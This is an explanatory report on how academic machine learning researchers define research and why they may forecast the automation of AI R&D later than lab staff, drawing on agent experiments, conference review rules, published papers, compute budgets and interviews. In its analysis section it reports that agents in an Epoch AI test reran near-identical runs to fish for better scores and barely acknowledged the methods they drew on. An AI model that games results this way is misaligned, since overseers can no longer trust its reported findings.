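# What academic machine learning researchers count as research when they judge its automation

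## What is meant by research and by automating it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which improve at a task by learning from data. Almost every product now called artificial intelligence (AI) comes from this field, including language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. Universities and companies both do machine learning research, and both now use AI for parts of it. Researchers disagree about how far this automation can go and how soon. Some of the disagreement may arise because they mean different things by "research".

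Two experiments from 2026 show the difficulty. In March, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who by then worked independently, set an AI agent (an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor) to speed up the training of a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). The same 20 changes made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster.

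*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, describes a harder test. Agents had to invent a new method of post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a model that has already learned to predict text. The method had to match the gains from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the processors on which AI models train. Sol reached 15% of the paper's gains, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable 5's technique produced no gains.

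An observer can say that Karpathy's agent did research and the Epoch AI agents did not, or that none of them did. Karpathy's agent produced something that a company would pay for. According to Kahn, critics replied that it had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that large labs had used for years to search automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy thought the comparison absurd, since AutoML mostly tries variations at random or by simulated evolution, while the agent wrote arbitrary code and learned from its earlier experiments. But even he did not call the agent's changes novel research. The Epoch AI agents attempted work that an academic would readily call research, but failed at it.

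Work on training a small model faster can produce new ideas as well as tuning. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on eight GPUs. *Aster* (2026), which presents an AI system of that name, reports that the first entries took 45 minutes. It also reports that the competition produced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the makers of the large model Kimi K2 then adopted. The Aster system's own entry cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by reworking low-level GPU code and removing repeated calculations. The contest scored both advances by the same rule, but most academics would call only Muon an idea.

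### How academic machine learning works

A machine learning professor typically leads a group of mostly doctoral students, funded largely by grants. The professor provides direction and, ideally, research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions, ideas or experiments are worth pursuing. Over four to six years, the students write most of the code, run most of the experiments, and learn taste by seeing some of their projects fail.

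The most important places to publish in machine learning are three yearly conferences, whereas in most sciences they are journals. The three are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit an anonymous paper of eight to ten pages, plus appendices, by a fixed deadline. In peer review, several other researchers, many of them doctoral students, read the paper, comment on it and score it. The authors answer the comments, and a more senior researcher weighs the exchange and recommends acceptance or rejection. The conferences reject most submissions.

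Academic careers depend on accepted papers. A doctoral thesis is often a handful of them bound together, and committees that hire professors or award grants look at the publication list before almost anything else. Work that cannot become a paper therefore does little for an academic's career. An 11% saving on one small model, with no general lesson, would probably be hard to publish.

The incentive these rules create is weak evidence that researchers equate research with new ideas in papers. It might plausibly lead some of them to that view, but a student may write for reviewers who want novelty and still know that most of the job was something else.

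### One project from question to paper

Suppose a doctoral student notices that when language models learn to program by trial and error, they receive only a pass or fail for each program. A failed program usually also produces an error message that shows where it broke, but the training discards it. The student's *question* is whether a model could learn from the message as well as the pass or fail.

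The *hypothesis* turns the question into a testable claim. Here, a model that sees its own failed attempt and the error message should write a better second answer, and a model trained to imitate the answers it gives with that information should improve faster than one that learns only from verdicts. The method in Epoch AI's test, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is of this kind, since the model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Choosing a question and choosing a hypothesis or method together make up ideation.

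The next step is the *design* of the experiment. The student needs a model small enough for the group's compute (its available processing power), a set of programming problems, an established method to compare against, and a measure of success. The student also plans versions of the method with one part removed, to find out which part is responsible for any improvement. The student then writes the *code*, usually by changing someone else's training software, and debugging it can take weeks. The *runs* crash, diverge, or turn out to need another setting, so the student monitors and restarts them.

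In the *analysis*, the student works out whether the gain is real. Two runs of the same method give slightly different scores by chance, so a student who repeats a run often enough will eventually see an improvement. Owen and Bye found that both agents in the Epoch AI test reran near-identical training runs and kept the better scores. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model). In the *paper*, which comes last, the student compares the result with earlier work and argues that it adds something. The agents went wrong here too, since they barely acknowledged the existing methods they had drawn on.

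Execution consists of design, code, runs, analysis and writing, and it can evidently be hard even for an agent that already has the idea. Owen and Bye also tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method, apparently from memory, but still fell short of the original score. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results.

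Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, go through the same stages, though in different proportions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides their work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, a division that would suit a university group nearly as well. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers from companies, universities and government, separates the tasks of research scientists from those of research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Engineers write and repair code, monitor experiments, look for efficiency gains, build simulated environments and collect data. Having the idea is one of these many tasks, though possibly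 an important one.

Definitions also differ in what the work is for. Toner and colleagues define AI R&D (research and development) as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. By that definition, Karpathy's agent clearly did AI R&D and a beautiful theorem that improves no system does not count, though a conference reviewer might well rank the theorem higher.

### Three meanings of "automating AI research"

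People use the phrase for at least three things, and a forecast about one of them tells us little about the others.

The most modest sense of automation is *doing the tasks*, where AI carries out some of the work in the stages above. Chan and colleagues use "automation" this way, with degrees ranging from an AI that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that handle the whole pipeline. Toner and colleagues define it more broadly still, counting any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, and in this sense automation began some time ago.

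*Replacing the researcher* requires more, because a researcher also decides what to do next. An AI might do 95 of a researcher's 100 tasks without replacing the researcher, who would still do the other five. OpenAI's stated goals illustrate the difference. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, it says, people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

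*Speeding up AI progress* means increasing the rate at which new models improve on earlier ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for such a speed-up at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Progress can speed up without any researcher losing a job, and it may hardly speed up even if AI takes over most of the tasks.

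Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains why. Let *p* be the share of a project's time spent on work AI can accelerate, and *s* the factor by which AI accelerates it. The whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over half as long as before, because the other half takes the same time. Even if AI accelerates nine-tenths of the work a hundredfold, the project speeds up only about ninefold. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, raises this worry, that the slowest component sets the pace of AI progress. The formula assumes that a project's stages are fixed, but in real projects they can change. For example, a lab that can produce code with almost no effort can run experiments that nobody would have bothered to code by hand.

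Toner and colleagues describe other ways in which the meanings differ. In their "expanding pie" model, human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people stay central even if progress is very fast. In the "fizzle", AI automates more and more of the work, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early. In the "explosion", the improvements compound and human involvement falls towards zero. Someone who believes in the expanding pie could say without contradiction that AI will transform the pace of the field and that nobody will automate AI research soon.

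By late 2026 AI was doing a large share of the tasks, but people were still choosing the work. OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher worked (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's November figures showed agents finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Outside the big labs, *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that completed a whole post-training project for about $12,000, with the narrow range of their ideas as the clearest remaining limit. On a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, the best of 18 models closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record (Prime Intellect, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*). A program can check or score the results of all these jobs. METR's November update added tasks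 that call for judgement, including designing new tests of AI models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Reliability was another weakness. On a benchmark-based estimate, the best agents should succeed four times in five at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, but OpenAI's estimate from its own internal work was about twelve minutes, 133 times shorter (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

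### The account of why academics expect it late

Evidence this mixed leaves room for very different forecasts. One common explanation of why academics and lab staff differ has three steps:

1. Academics hold the academic picture of research, in which research consists of formulating problems, finding new concepts, proving theorems and running experiments on little compute, all of it reported in papers.
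2. They therefore hear "automating AI research" as "automating original insight".
3. They therefore expect it later than people at frontier labs do.

The steps sound as if each follows from the one before, but any of them can fail while the others stand.

The claim about the academic picture fails if academics do count a good dataset or a well-built piece of software as research. It also fails if lab researchers hold the same picture, because the picture then cannot explain a difference between the two groups. They might hold it, since most of them came through the same doctoral programmes. The claim about how academics hear the phrase could fail even if the picture is accurate. A professor may reserve the word "research" for insight and yet, when a survey asks about automating AI research, think of the coding agents that students use all day. Much would depend on the wording of the question.

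The claim about dates is the most likely to be wrong. Academics may not expect automation later, or they may expect it later for reasons unrelated to insight, such as agents that fudge their results, too little compute, or slow stages that limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) already thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas, so the view that idea generation will be automated last is not new.

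This account explains why academics hold their forecast, so it could be entirely correct and the forecast could still come true. If AI progress does depend on original insight, then academics who expect automation late because they have insight in mind are focusing on the right thing.

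## What conference rules, published papers and budgets treat as research

The account of why academics expect automation late begins with a claim about what they count as research, namely formulating problems, finding new concepts, proving theorems and running small experiments. One can test this claim by asking academics, or by examining the instructions that conferences give to reviewers, the reviews, the papers, and the amount of compute behind the papers. This second kind of evidence bears on all four parts of the claim but supports some much better than others.

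### What the venues ask reviewers to reward

Reviewers for NeurIPS in 2026 had to judge the quality, clarity, significance and originality of each submission. Quality means that the work is technically sound and its evidence supports its claims. A paper is significant if others are likely to use or build on its results, if it handles a difficult task better than earlier work, or if it offers something unique, such as a dataset. Originality covers new methods, tasks, ways of framing a problem and measures of performance. It also covers new combinations of existing techniques, if the authors explain the reasoning behind the combination. NeurIPS adds that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and it counts new insights from evaluating existing methods, or demonstrated gains in efficiency, as equally valuable. Taken literally, that would cover even the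 faster training that Karpathy's agent achieved.

Authors also assign their submission to one of five types, and reviewers interpret the criteria differently for each. NeurIPS expects most papers to be *General*. *Theory* papers rest on proofs. *Use-Inspired* papers design an approach for a real application, often with help from experts in that field. *Negative Results* papers explain a failure or limit that contradicts what most researchers believed. *Concept & Feasibility* papers present a highly novel idea that is too large for one paper to validate. This last type comes closest to what people mean by original scientific insight. NeurIPS gives it a separate category with a high bar for originality, which suggests that the organisers don't think the ordinary paper consists of such an idea.

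NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, reviews datasets and evaluation methods in a separate track with the same timetable and overall review process as the main track. This is strong evidence that academics count datasets as research, although a sceptic could point out that the track is separate.

ICML's 2026 review form is similar. Reviewers score soundness, presentation, significance and originality from one to four. They can find originality in a creative combination of existing ideas, an application to a real use, or the removal of a restrictive assumption from an earlier theorem, and the form repeats the NeurIPS remark about new methods almost word for word. Reviewers also give an overall recommendation from one to six. ICML describes the top two grades in terms of impact, and the next one down as a contribution that others are likely to build on. None of the six descriptions mentions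 originality, and novelty comes up only in the lowest grade, which is for papers with well-known results.

Under its 2026 guide, ICLR judges a submission solely on whether it contributes new knowledge and enough value to the community. The knowledge can be empirical, theoretical or mainly useful to practitioners, and a paper need not beat the best existing results.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year round, goes furthest in accepting work without a new method. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers must judge whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would find the results interesting. TMLR deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and tells reviewers not to reject a paper because its method is not new enough. A systematic study of whether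 a published method holds up elsewhere can pass, while a student report that reruns a published paper's experiments can fail if nobody else would learn anything from it. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* exclude papers that merely re-implement an existing idea or falsely claim novelty.

So none of the four venues requires a new method, but organisers seldom write down that originality does not require one unless some reviewers have been acting as if it did.

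### Formulating problems

Of the four parts of the academic picture, the rules most plainly support problem formulation. ICLR asks its reviewers to answer first what specific question or problem the paper tackles. Its guide also reprints a favourable and an unfavourable review from earlier conferences as models. The unfavourable one concerns a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper proposed a way to stop programs from carrying over too much of what they learn in one situation to the next. The reviewer gives four reasons for rejection, none of them a lack of novelty: the algorithm lacks justification, the authors never clearly show that the problem exists, the experiments are hard to understand, and the writing is imprecise.

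NeurIPS applies a similar test to Use-Inspired papers. The need must come from people outside the conference, and reviewers should object if the use seems invented to show off a method. ICML goes further and has a track for position papers, which argue for, say, a research priority or a change in how the field evaluates its work. The track excludes technical research that takes no position.

Reviewers do sometimes praise papers for posing new problems. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, had an AI model pick out the passages in ICLR 2026 reviews where a reviewer affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. They print three examples of praise. One reviewer credits a paper with a "completely new, critical, and timely research problem". Another says a paper's use of historical archives sets it apart from almost everything else at the conference. Only the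 third praises a technique, a new constraint on diffusion models (the systems behind most image generators). The researchers chose these passages as illustrations, so the passages show what reviewers can find original but not how often they do.

Most papers probably take their problem from someone else. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described the typical conference paper as containing an established or new problem, a demonstration of an algorithm or an analysis, and experimental results. They thought this format poorly suited to asking whether the problems were valid. They were giving their impression and did not count papers, but there are still practical reasons to use an established problem. Other groups have already built the datasets and measured the rival methods, so a student can compare a new method with numbers that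 reviewers trust. A student with a new problem must also build the test and persuade reviewers that it is needed. An ICLR reviewer quoted by Sternlicht and colleagues faulted the makers of a set of simulated environments for not making a compelling case that it filled a known gap.

### Finding new concepts

Conceptual novelty is the most important part of the account, because it turns "automating AI research" into "automating original insight". Reviewers write about it a great deal. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the remarks on novelty from the reviews of 1,684 papers at EMNLP 2023, a leading conference on language technology, and found an average of 7.7 per paper. About five sentences of each paper's introduction described what was new.

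A lack of novelty seems to hurt a paper's ratings more than novelty helps them. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the strengths and weaknesses in reviews of 4,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 into categories such as novelty, experiments and writing. They then fitted a statistical model that used these categories and the length of the reviewer's comments to predict whether the reviewer's rating was low, just below the borderline, just above it or high. Complaints about novelty and contribution had the largest weight, 0.47, followed by complaints about experiments at 0.32. Praise for novelty and praise for experiments each had a weight of 0.18, the lowest of the eleven features they list.

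This is weaker evidence than it looks. Kargaran and colleagues scored their model's predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.43 using only the length of the comments, and 0.49 with all the categories added. Knowing what reviewers complained about therefore improved the predictions fairly little. A reviewer who dislikes a paper for some other reason can also call it incremental, in which case the complaint about novelty reflects the low rating rather than explaining it.

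In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to score technical novelty and empirical novelty separately from the overall rating. For each kind of novelty, Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, took the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring papers among those whose reviewers agreed. Sorting these papers by technical novelty matched ICLR's decision to accept or reject in 93.5% of cases, and sorting by empirical novelty matched it in 97.0%. Novelty therefore appears to decide acceptance, at least among these papers.

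Liu and Zhai then tried a range of automatic novelty measures on the same papers, and only one correlated well with the reviewers' scores. In that measure, a language model reads a paper alongside summaries of related earlier work. Its correlation with the scores for technical novelty was 0.69, and it was still 0.68 when they swapped in the related work of another paper chosen at random. A paper is novel only in relation to earlier work, so the measure must reflect something else, apparently the model's general impression of the title and abstract. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. Liu and Zhai conclude that reviewers' novelty scores are entangled with their view of a paper's overall quality. The samples were small and came from the extremes, where the entanglement is probably worst, but the result makes it risky to read "not novel" in a review as a judgement about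 concepts alone.

#### What counts as a new idea

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, used the same ICLR scores to build a benchmark for AI judges of research ideas. They started with 6,410 papers and dropped about 45% because the scores differed by more than a point, either between reviewers or between the two kinds of novelty. Further checks left 1,381 papers. Schopf and Färber averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper, sorted the averages into five grades and wrote a description of each grade.

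| Grade | Description (shortened) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything in the idea already exists | 75 |
| 2 | A minor variation on existing work | 299 |
| 3 | Known approaches in a new combination or context, or an incremental update | 436 |
| 4 | Introduces aspects that no earlier work contains | 403 |
| 5 | Highly innovative, and may open new research directions | 168 |

About 59% of these submissions fall in the first three grades, and 12% in the top one. Even allowing for the heavy filtering, ICLR's reviewers did not see a new concept in most of what researchers submitted. Many of these papers would have been rejected, but the people who wrote them were doing research in any ordinary sense.

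The middle grade also differs from the official definitions. NeurIPS and ICML both say that a new combination of known techniques can make a paper original, but Schopf and Färber put it on the same level as an incremental update. The wording is theirs, not the reviewers', but they are researchers in the field trying to describe what its reviewers mean by novelty.

Many reviewers seem to draw the line where Schopf and Färber do. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, read the passages on novelty in the reviews of 182 ICLR 2025 submissions. Reviewers checked how submissions described earlier work, looked for missing comparisons, and separated improvements in implementation from conceptual advances. The sample was selected for papers whose reviews mentioned novelty often, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed in their conclusion about novelty only 63% of the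 time. Still, separating implementation from concept is close to what the account says academics do when they hear the word "research".

Sternlicht and colleagues give the bluntest examples. One ICLR 2026 reviewer dismissed a system for detecting objects in three dimensions as "procedural integration of existing components", with no new learning formulation or analytical insight. Another, reviewing a recipe for training models to understand video, thought readers could see it as "a large-scale engineering effort" with no fundamentally new algorithm. The same reviewer said the paper's contribution was a novel combination and testing of existing techniques "rather than the introduction of a new method". The AI model that extracted this last remark classified it as criticism, but the doctoral student who checked the model's work read it as praise. The student was right by the definitions of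 NeurIPS and ICML, but the AI model's classification was probably closer to what the reviewer meant, given the reviewer's other comments.

This narrowness dates back to at least 2018, when *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, a short critique, observed that nearly every call for papers used the word "novel", that organisers rarely defined it, and that people mostly took it to mean a new algorithm or model. Its example of a better approach was a track for applied work at KDD, a data science conference, but even that track required a "novel artifact that has real users". NeurIPS and ICML have since written broad definitions, though some reviewers evidently still apply the narrow one. Sternlicht and colleagues instructed AI judges of novelty not to assume that a new training method is more novel than a new analysis, evaluation or task, apparently because they expected the judges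 to do so.

Conferences also accept work that doesn't introduce a new concept. In Wu and colleagues' worked example, reviewers praised the novelty of a benchmark that tests what language models know about the colour, size and height of objects, though it involves no new algorithm. Acceptance also depends on factors unrelated to a paper's ideas. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Among papers with low or borderline scores, those whose authors replied to reviewers faster and at greater length were accepted more often. Clearer writing was also associated with acceptance. Some of these associations surely arise because a strong paper makes it easier to reply well.

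#### What the papers themselves emphasise

Papers are evidence as well as reviews, because authors decide what to present as their contribution. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers sentence by sentence. Performance was the value authors appealed to most, and novelty and building on past work were also among the most common. According to Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), authors mostly stressed that their method or theoretical result was new. Very few based their case on applying an existing method to a new domain, on a synthesis, or on a critique of earlier work.

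That matches the academic picture well, but the papers date from before 2020, so they predate almost all research on large language models. Birhane and colleagues also chose heavily cited papers, and ordinary, uncited papers could look quite different.

### Proving theorems

NeurIPS counts theory as research and tells reviewers not to penalise a Theory paper for lacking experiments. An algorithm in such a paper need not outperform the best methods in use. The main criterion is whether the proofs are correct, and reviewers should examine the core arguments closely enough to be confident in them. A new mathematical framework or progress on a known open problem can make the paper significant, and a new proof technique can make it original.

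In the ICLR guide's favourable model review, the reviewer leans towards accepting a paper but examines its theorems and experiments about equally closely. The paper derives a reinforcement learning method from a mathematical treatment of learning as a game between two players. The reviewer suspects that one theorem had already appeared in an earlier paper, asks whether another is completely new, and cannot follow one step of a proof on page 18. The reviewer also asks for performance graphs on more than one task, a comparison of running times, and the results for settings that the authors tried but did not report.

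Papers that mix theory and experiments seem much more common than pure theory. Lipton and Steinhardt describe the typical paper as an algorithm, an analysis or both, followed by experiments, and NeurIPS treats papers that rest mainly on proofs as a special type while expecting most submissions to be General. Theory still appears to have more prestige than its share of papers would suggest. Lipton and Steinhardt list "mathiness", mathematics that impresses or obscures where it should clarify, among the field's troubling trends. Authors would have no reason to add unnecessary equations to an empirical paper unless they believed that reviewers gave credit for them.

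### Running experiments on little compute

Both of ICLR's example reviews are of papers that tested algorithms on very small problems. One algorithm balances a jointed pendulum, and the other drives an underpowered car out of a valley, swings up a two-part arm and plays the video game Pong. A laptop has enough computing power for the car and arm problems. Neither reviewer objects to the scale. The reviews come from earlier conferences, and large language models have since changed what many papers test, but ICLR still presents these reviews to its reviewers as good examples.

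Academics mostly work at this sort of scale because they cannot afford anything else. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The researchers typically had one to eight GPUs for days or weeks at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey was small and is now two years old, which is a long time in this field. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reports that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, up from 60% the year before, while academic institutions still produced the most highly cited papers.

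Academic budgets favour questions that need little computation. A student might want to know whether a model learns to program faster when it can see its own error messages. A fair comparison might need two versions of the method, four sets of programming problems and five repeats of each, or 40 training runs. If each run trains a small model and occupies one GPU for a day, eight GPUs finish in five days. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers commonly complain of weak comparisons and too few datasets. If a reviewer asked for two more rival methods and two more sets of problems, the student would need 120 runs, which would take fifteen days. If the question concerned a model that takes a thousand times as much computation to train, the original 40 runs alone would keep the eight GPUs busy for almost fourteen years.

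The student therefore needs a question whose answer is probably the same for small and large models, and an effect big enough to show in a few runs. An idea about why a method works often fits. If error messages carry information that a pass or fail result leaves out, this should show in a small model too, and a clever experiment can isolate it. A theorem fits even better because it needs no GPUs. Questions about how much data a very large model needs, or which of several hundred small adjustments still help at full scale, do not fit. Academics with small budgets therefore tend to work on problems that one good idea can settle. Each agent in Epoch AI's test received 3,000 GPU-hours, or about sixteen days on eight GPUs, so the test was roughly an academic-sized project, and the agents lacked the kind of idea such a project needs.

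But a small budget does not by itself make research conceptual. Plenty of university groups could afford to do the kind of tuning that Karpathy's agent did, build a dataset, check whether a published result holds up, or test a model that someone else has trained. None of these needs a new concept. The expectation that reviewers will call it engineering discourages a student from spending a year on cheap tuning. Academics' view of research as conceptual seems to depend on both a lack of compute, which rules out large experiments, and reviewers' taste, which rules out many small ones.

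The restriction to small experiments also limits progress less than it might seem. Academics who claim that small experiments can yield ideas that matter at scale can cite Muon, an optimizer that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun.

### What academics publish and what they prize

Each of the four parts of the picture can be right or wrong independently of the others. Academics publish small experiments but don't value them for being small. Theorems and new problems are respected but appear less often. Reviewers ask most insistently for conceptual novelty, though most submissions have little of it, according to the scores that Schopf and Färber collected.

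TMLR separates soundness from significance and novelty more clearly than the conferences do. It accepts sound papers of modest significance, then gives some papers a certification. One certification is for significant and novel contributions, the kind that a leading conference would probably pick out for a talk or a special mention. Another is for papers whose main purpose is to reproduce published work, if they add enough analysis of their own. The editors therefore treat a careful reproduction as research that can deserve recognition without being novel. Conferences judge both soundness and novelty in a single decision. In Kargaran and colleagues' data, reviewers of low-rated papers mostly criticise unclear writing and weak experiments, while reviewers of high-rated papers praise original ideas and elegant methods. Competent execution seems to keep a paper out of the low-rated group, and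 originality stands out in the high-rated one.

The academic view of research is therefore too narrow to describe what academics publish. It leaves out datasets, evaluations, applications and reproductions, all of which the main venues officially recognise, and the experimental work that reviewers demand for every kind of paper. It is fairly accurate about how much academics prize new concepts and, though there is less evidence for this, theory.

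The published record probably also makes research look more conceptual than it was. Lipton and Steinhardt complained that authors often credit a gain to a new model design when it really came from careful tuning of the settings. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom found an example in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). They tuned an older, simpler type of language model as thoroughly as its successors, and it beat them. The papers that introduced those successors had presented new ideas, but at least part of the measured progress had come from tuning. A professor whose students spend most of their week debugging is much less likely to miss this than someone who knows machine learning only from its papers.

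## What academics say in interviews and surveys

Conference rules and reviews show that academics prize new concepts but also publish a good deal else. They don't show what professors take "automating AI research" to mean. Interviewers have discussed that question at length with a few researchers, and survey teams have put versions of it to thousands. Most of the answers came before anyone had tested agents on a researcher's own open question, so the respondents were making predictions.

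### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the closest comparison of universities with labs. It reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Nine of the researchers worked at universities: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students, one of them in a neighbouring science. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had previously worked at one. The other five came from big technology companies, a startup and nonprofits.

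Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems designing better successors). They then wrote to people who had built tools for AI-assisted research, or had argued for or against an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. Another eight came from 2024 NeurIPS and ICLR workshops on subjects like AI that writes code, and the other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. An academic who studies medical images, for example, and has never thought about AI doing research had almost no chance of an invitation. Field and colleagues sought out critics, but the nine academics they interviewed probably took the idea more seriously than most machine learning academics do, so the study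 may understate academic scepticism.

When a technical term first came up, the interviewers gave every participant the same definition. They described the systems under discussion as AI "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Field and colleagues had started with a stricter definition, under which the AI could replace any remote research worker at a leading company, but loosened it to avoid steering participants towards one scenario. If academics expect automation later than lab staff do only because they understand the term differently, a shared definition should shrink the disagreement. It probably did somewhat, but "meaningfully contribute" is so broad that participants could still decide for themselves what sort of contribution counts. Karpathy's tuning agent would arguably qualify, and so would an AI that invented the next training method.

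The way the team sorted the answers is a weakness. Field read the transcripts and drew up the themes alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. For the charts that compare groups, Field and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read one transcript at a time and assign each participant a position. The one prompt they print, on whether labs will release their best research models, includes the participant's type of employer. If the other prompts did too, Claude had been told which participants were academics when it judged their optimism, and a bias towards rating professors as sceptical could have widened the gap.

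### Whether the path is clear

Seventeen of the interviewees described roughly the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then works with less and less supervision, and finally makes its own discoveries. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

They disagreed about whether step-by-step improvements would be enough to get there. Lab researchers mostly thought so. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. The former lab researchers had mixed views.

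With groups this small, only a very lopsided split means much. Suppose that six of the seven lab researchers had called the path clear and only four of the nine academics had. If those ten "clear" answers were distributed at random among the sixteen people, regardless of employer, the lab group would receive six or more of them about 12% of the time. Field and colleagues say that their sample was not random and that they make no claim about a consensus.

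A doctoral student at Stanford doubted that current language models could do "hard ideation", meaning coming up with ideas that change how a whole field works. The student argued that such ideas are very hard to evaluate because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will have that effect, and that having them takes a deeper kind of intelligence than brainstorming easy ones. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the few, and machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data.

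This student fits the account's description of an academic almost exactly. Field and colleagues also asked participants which milestones would show that AI was contributing to research, and the student named two. One was an AI proposing a new approach to post-training and confirming that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters. The other was an AI finding ways to make pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, significantly more efficient. The student expected "that to happen within the next one or two years", or by late 2027, counting from autumn 2025. So although this student thought that AI lacked the highest kind of insight, they still expected it to contribute very soon to research that speeds up AI.

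One of the professors went further and expected something like AutoML, a "humongous search" through the settings that people can vary when they train or run a model, with AI continually improving its own performance. This professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work in this way.

The student's work, as described, looks a lot like what Karpathy's agent did and involves hardly any original insight. The professor may have meant only that the junior part of research is search, and might have answered differently about a professor's work. Even so, the professor thought of tuning, not discovery, when the conversation turned to automation. Another of the three professors, at a Chinese university, said a key milestone would be an AI that writes 10,000 lines of correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build their models.

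Field and colleagues asked about an intelligence explosion as well as automation, and report that academics were more doubtful about explosive growth. Sixteen of the 25 transcripts contain technical reasons for doubting it. Compute comes up as a possible constraint in eleven transcripts and data in five. Only nine interviewees were academics, so at least seven of the sixteen who gave technical reasons worked elsewhere. A shortage of compute would slow AI progress even if AI did every research task well, so someone who rejects the explosion might still expect research to be automated.

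### Ideas and the work of testing them

Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often thought coming up with them would be harder to automate. Some called the ability AI lacks creativity, and others called it research taste. Two said AI can already produce ideas in bulk, and the hard part is validating them and throwing out the bad ones.

The fifteen people included both optimists and sceptics, and at least six were not academics. This complicates the account, because people at universities and labs made the same distinction but disagreed about how soon ideation would be automated.

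Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. All eight described research as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Six stressed planning and hypotheses, but described spending little time on them. They said writing and debugging code took most of their time, even as people became more senior.

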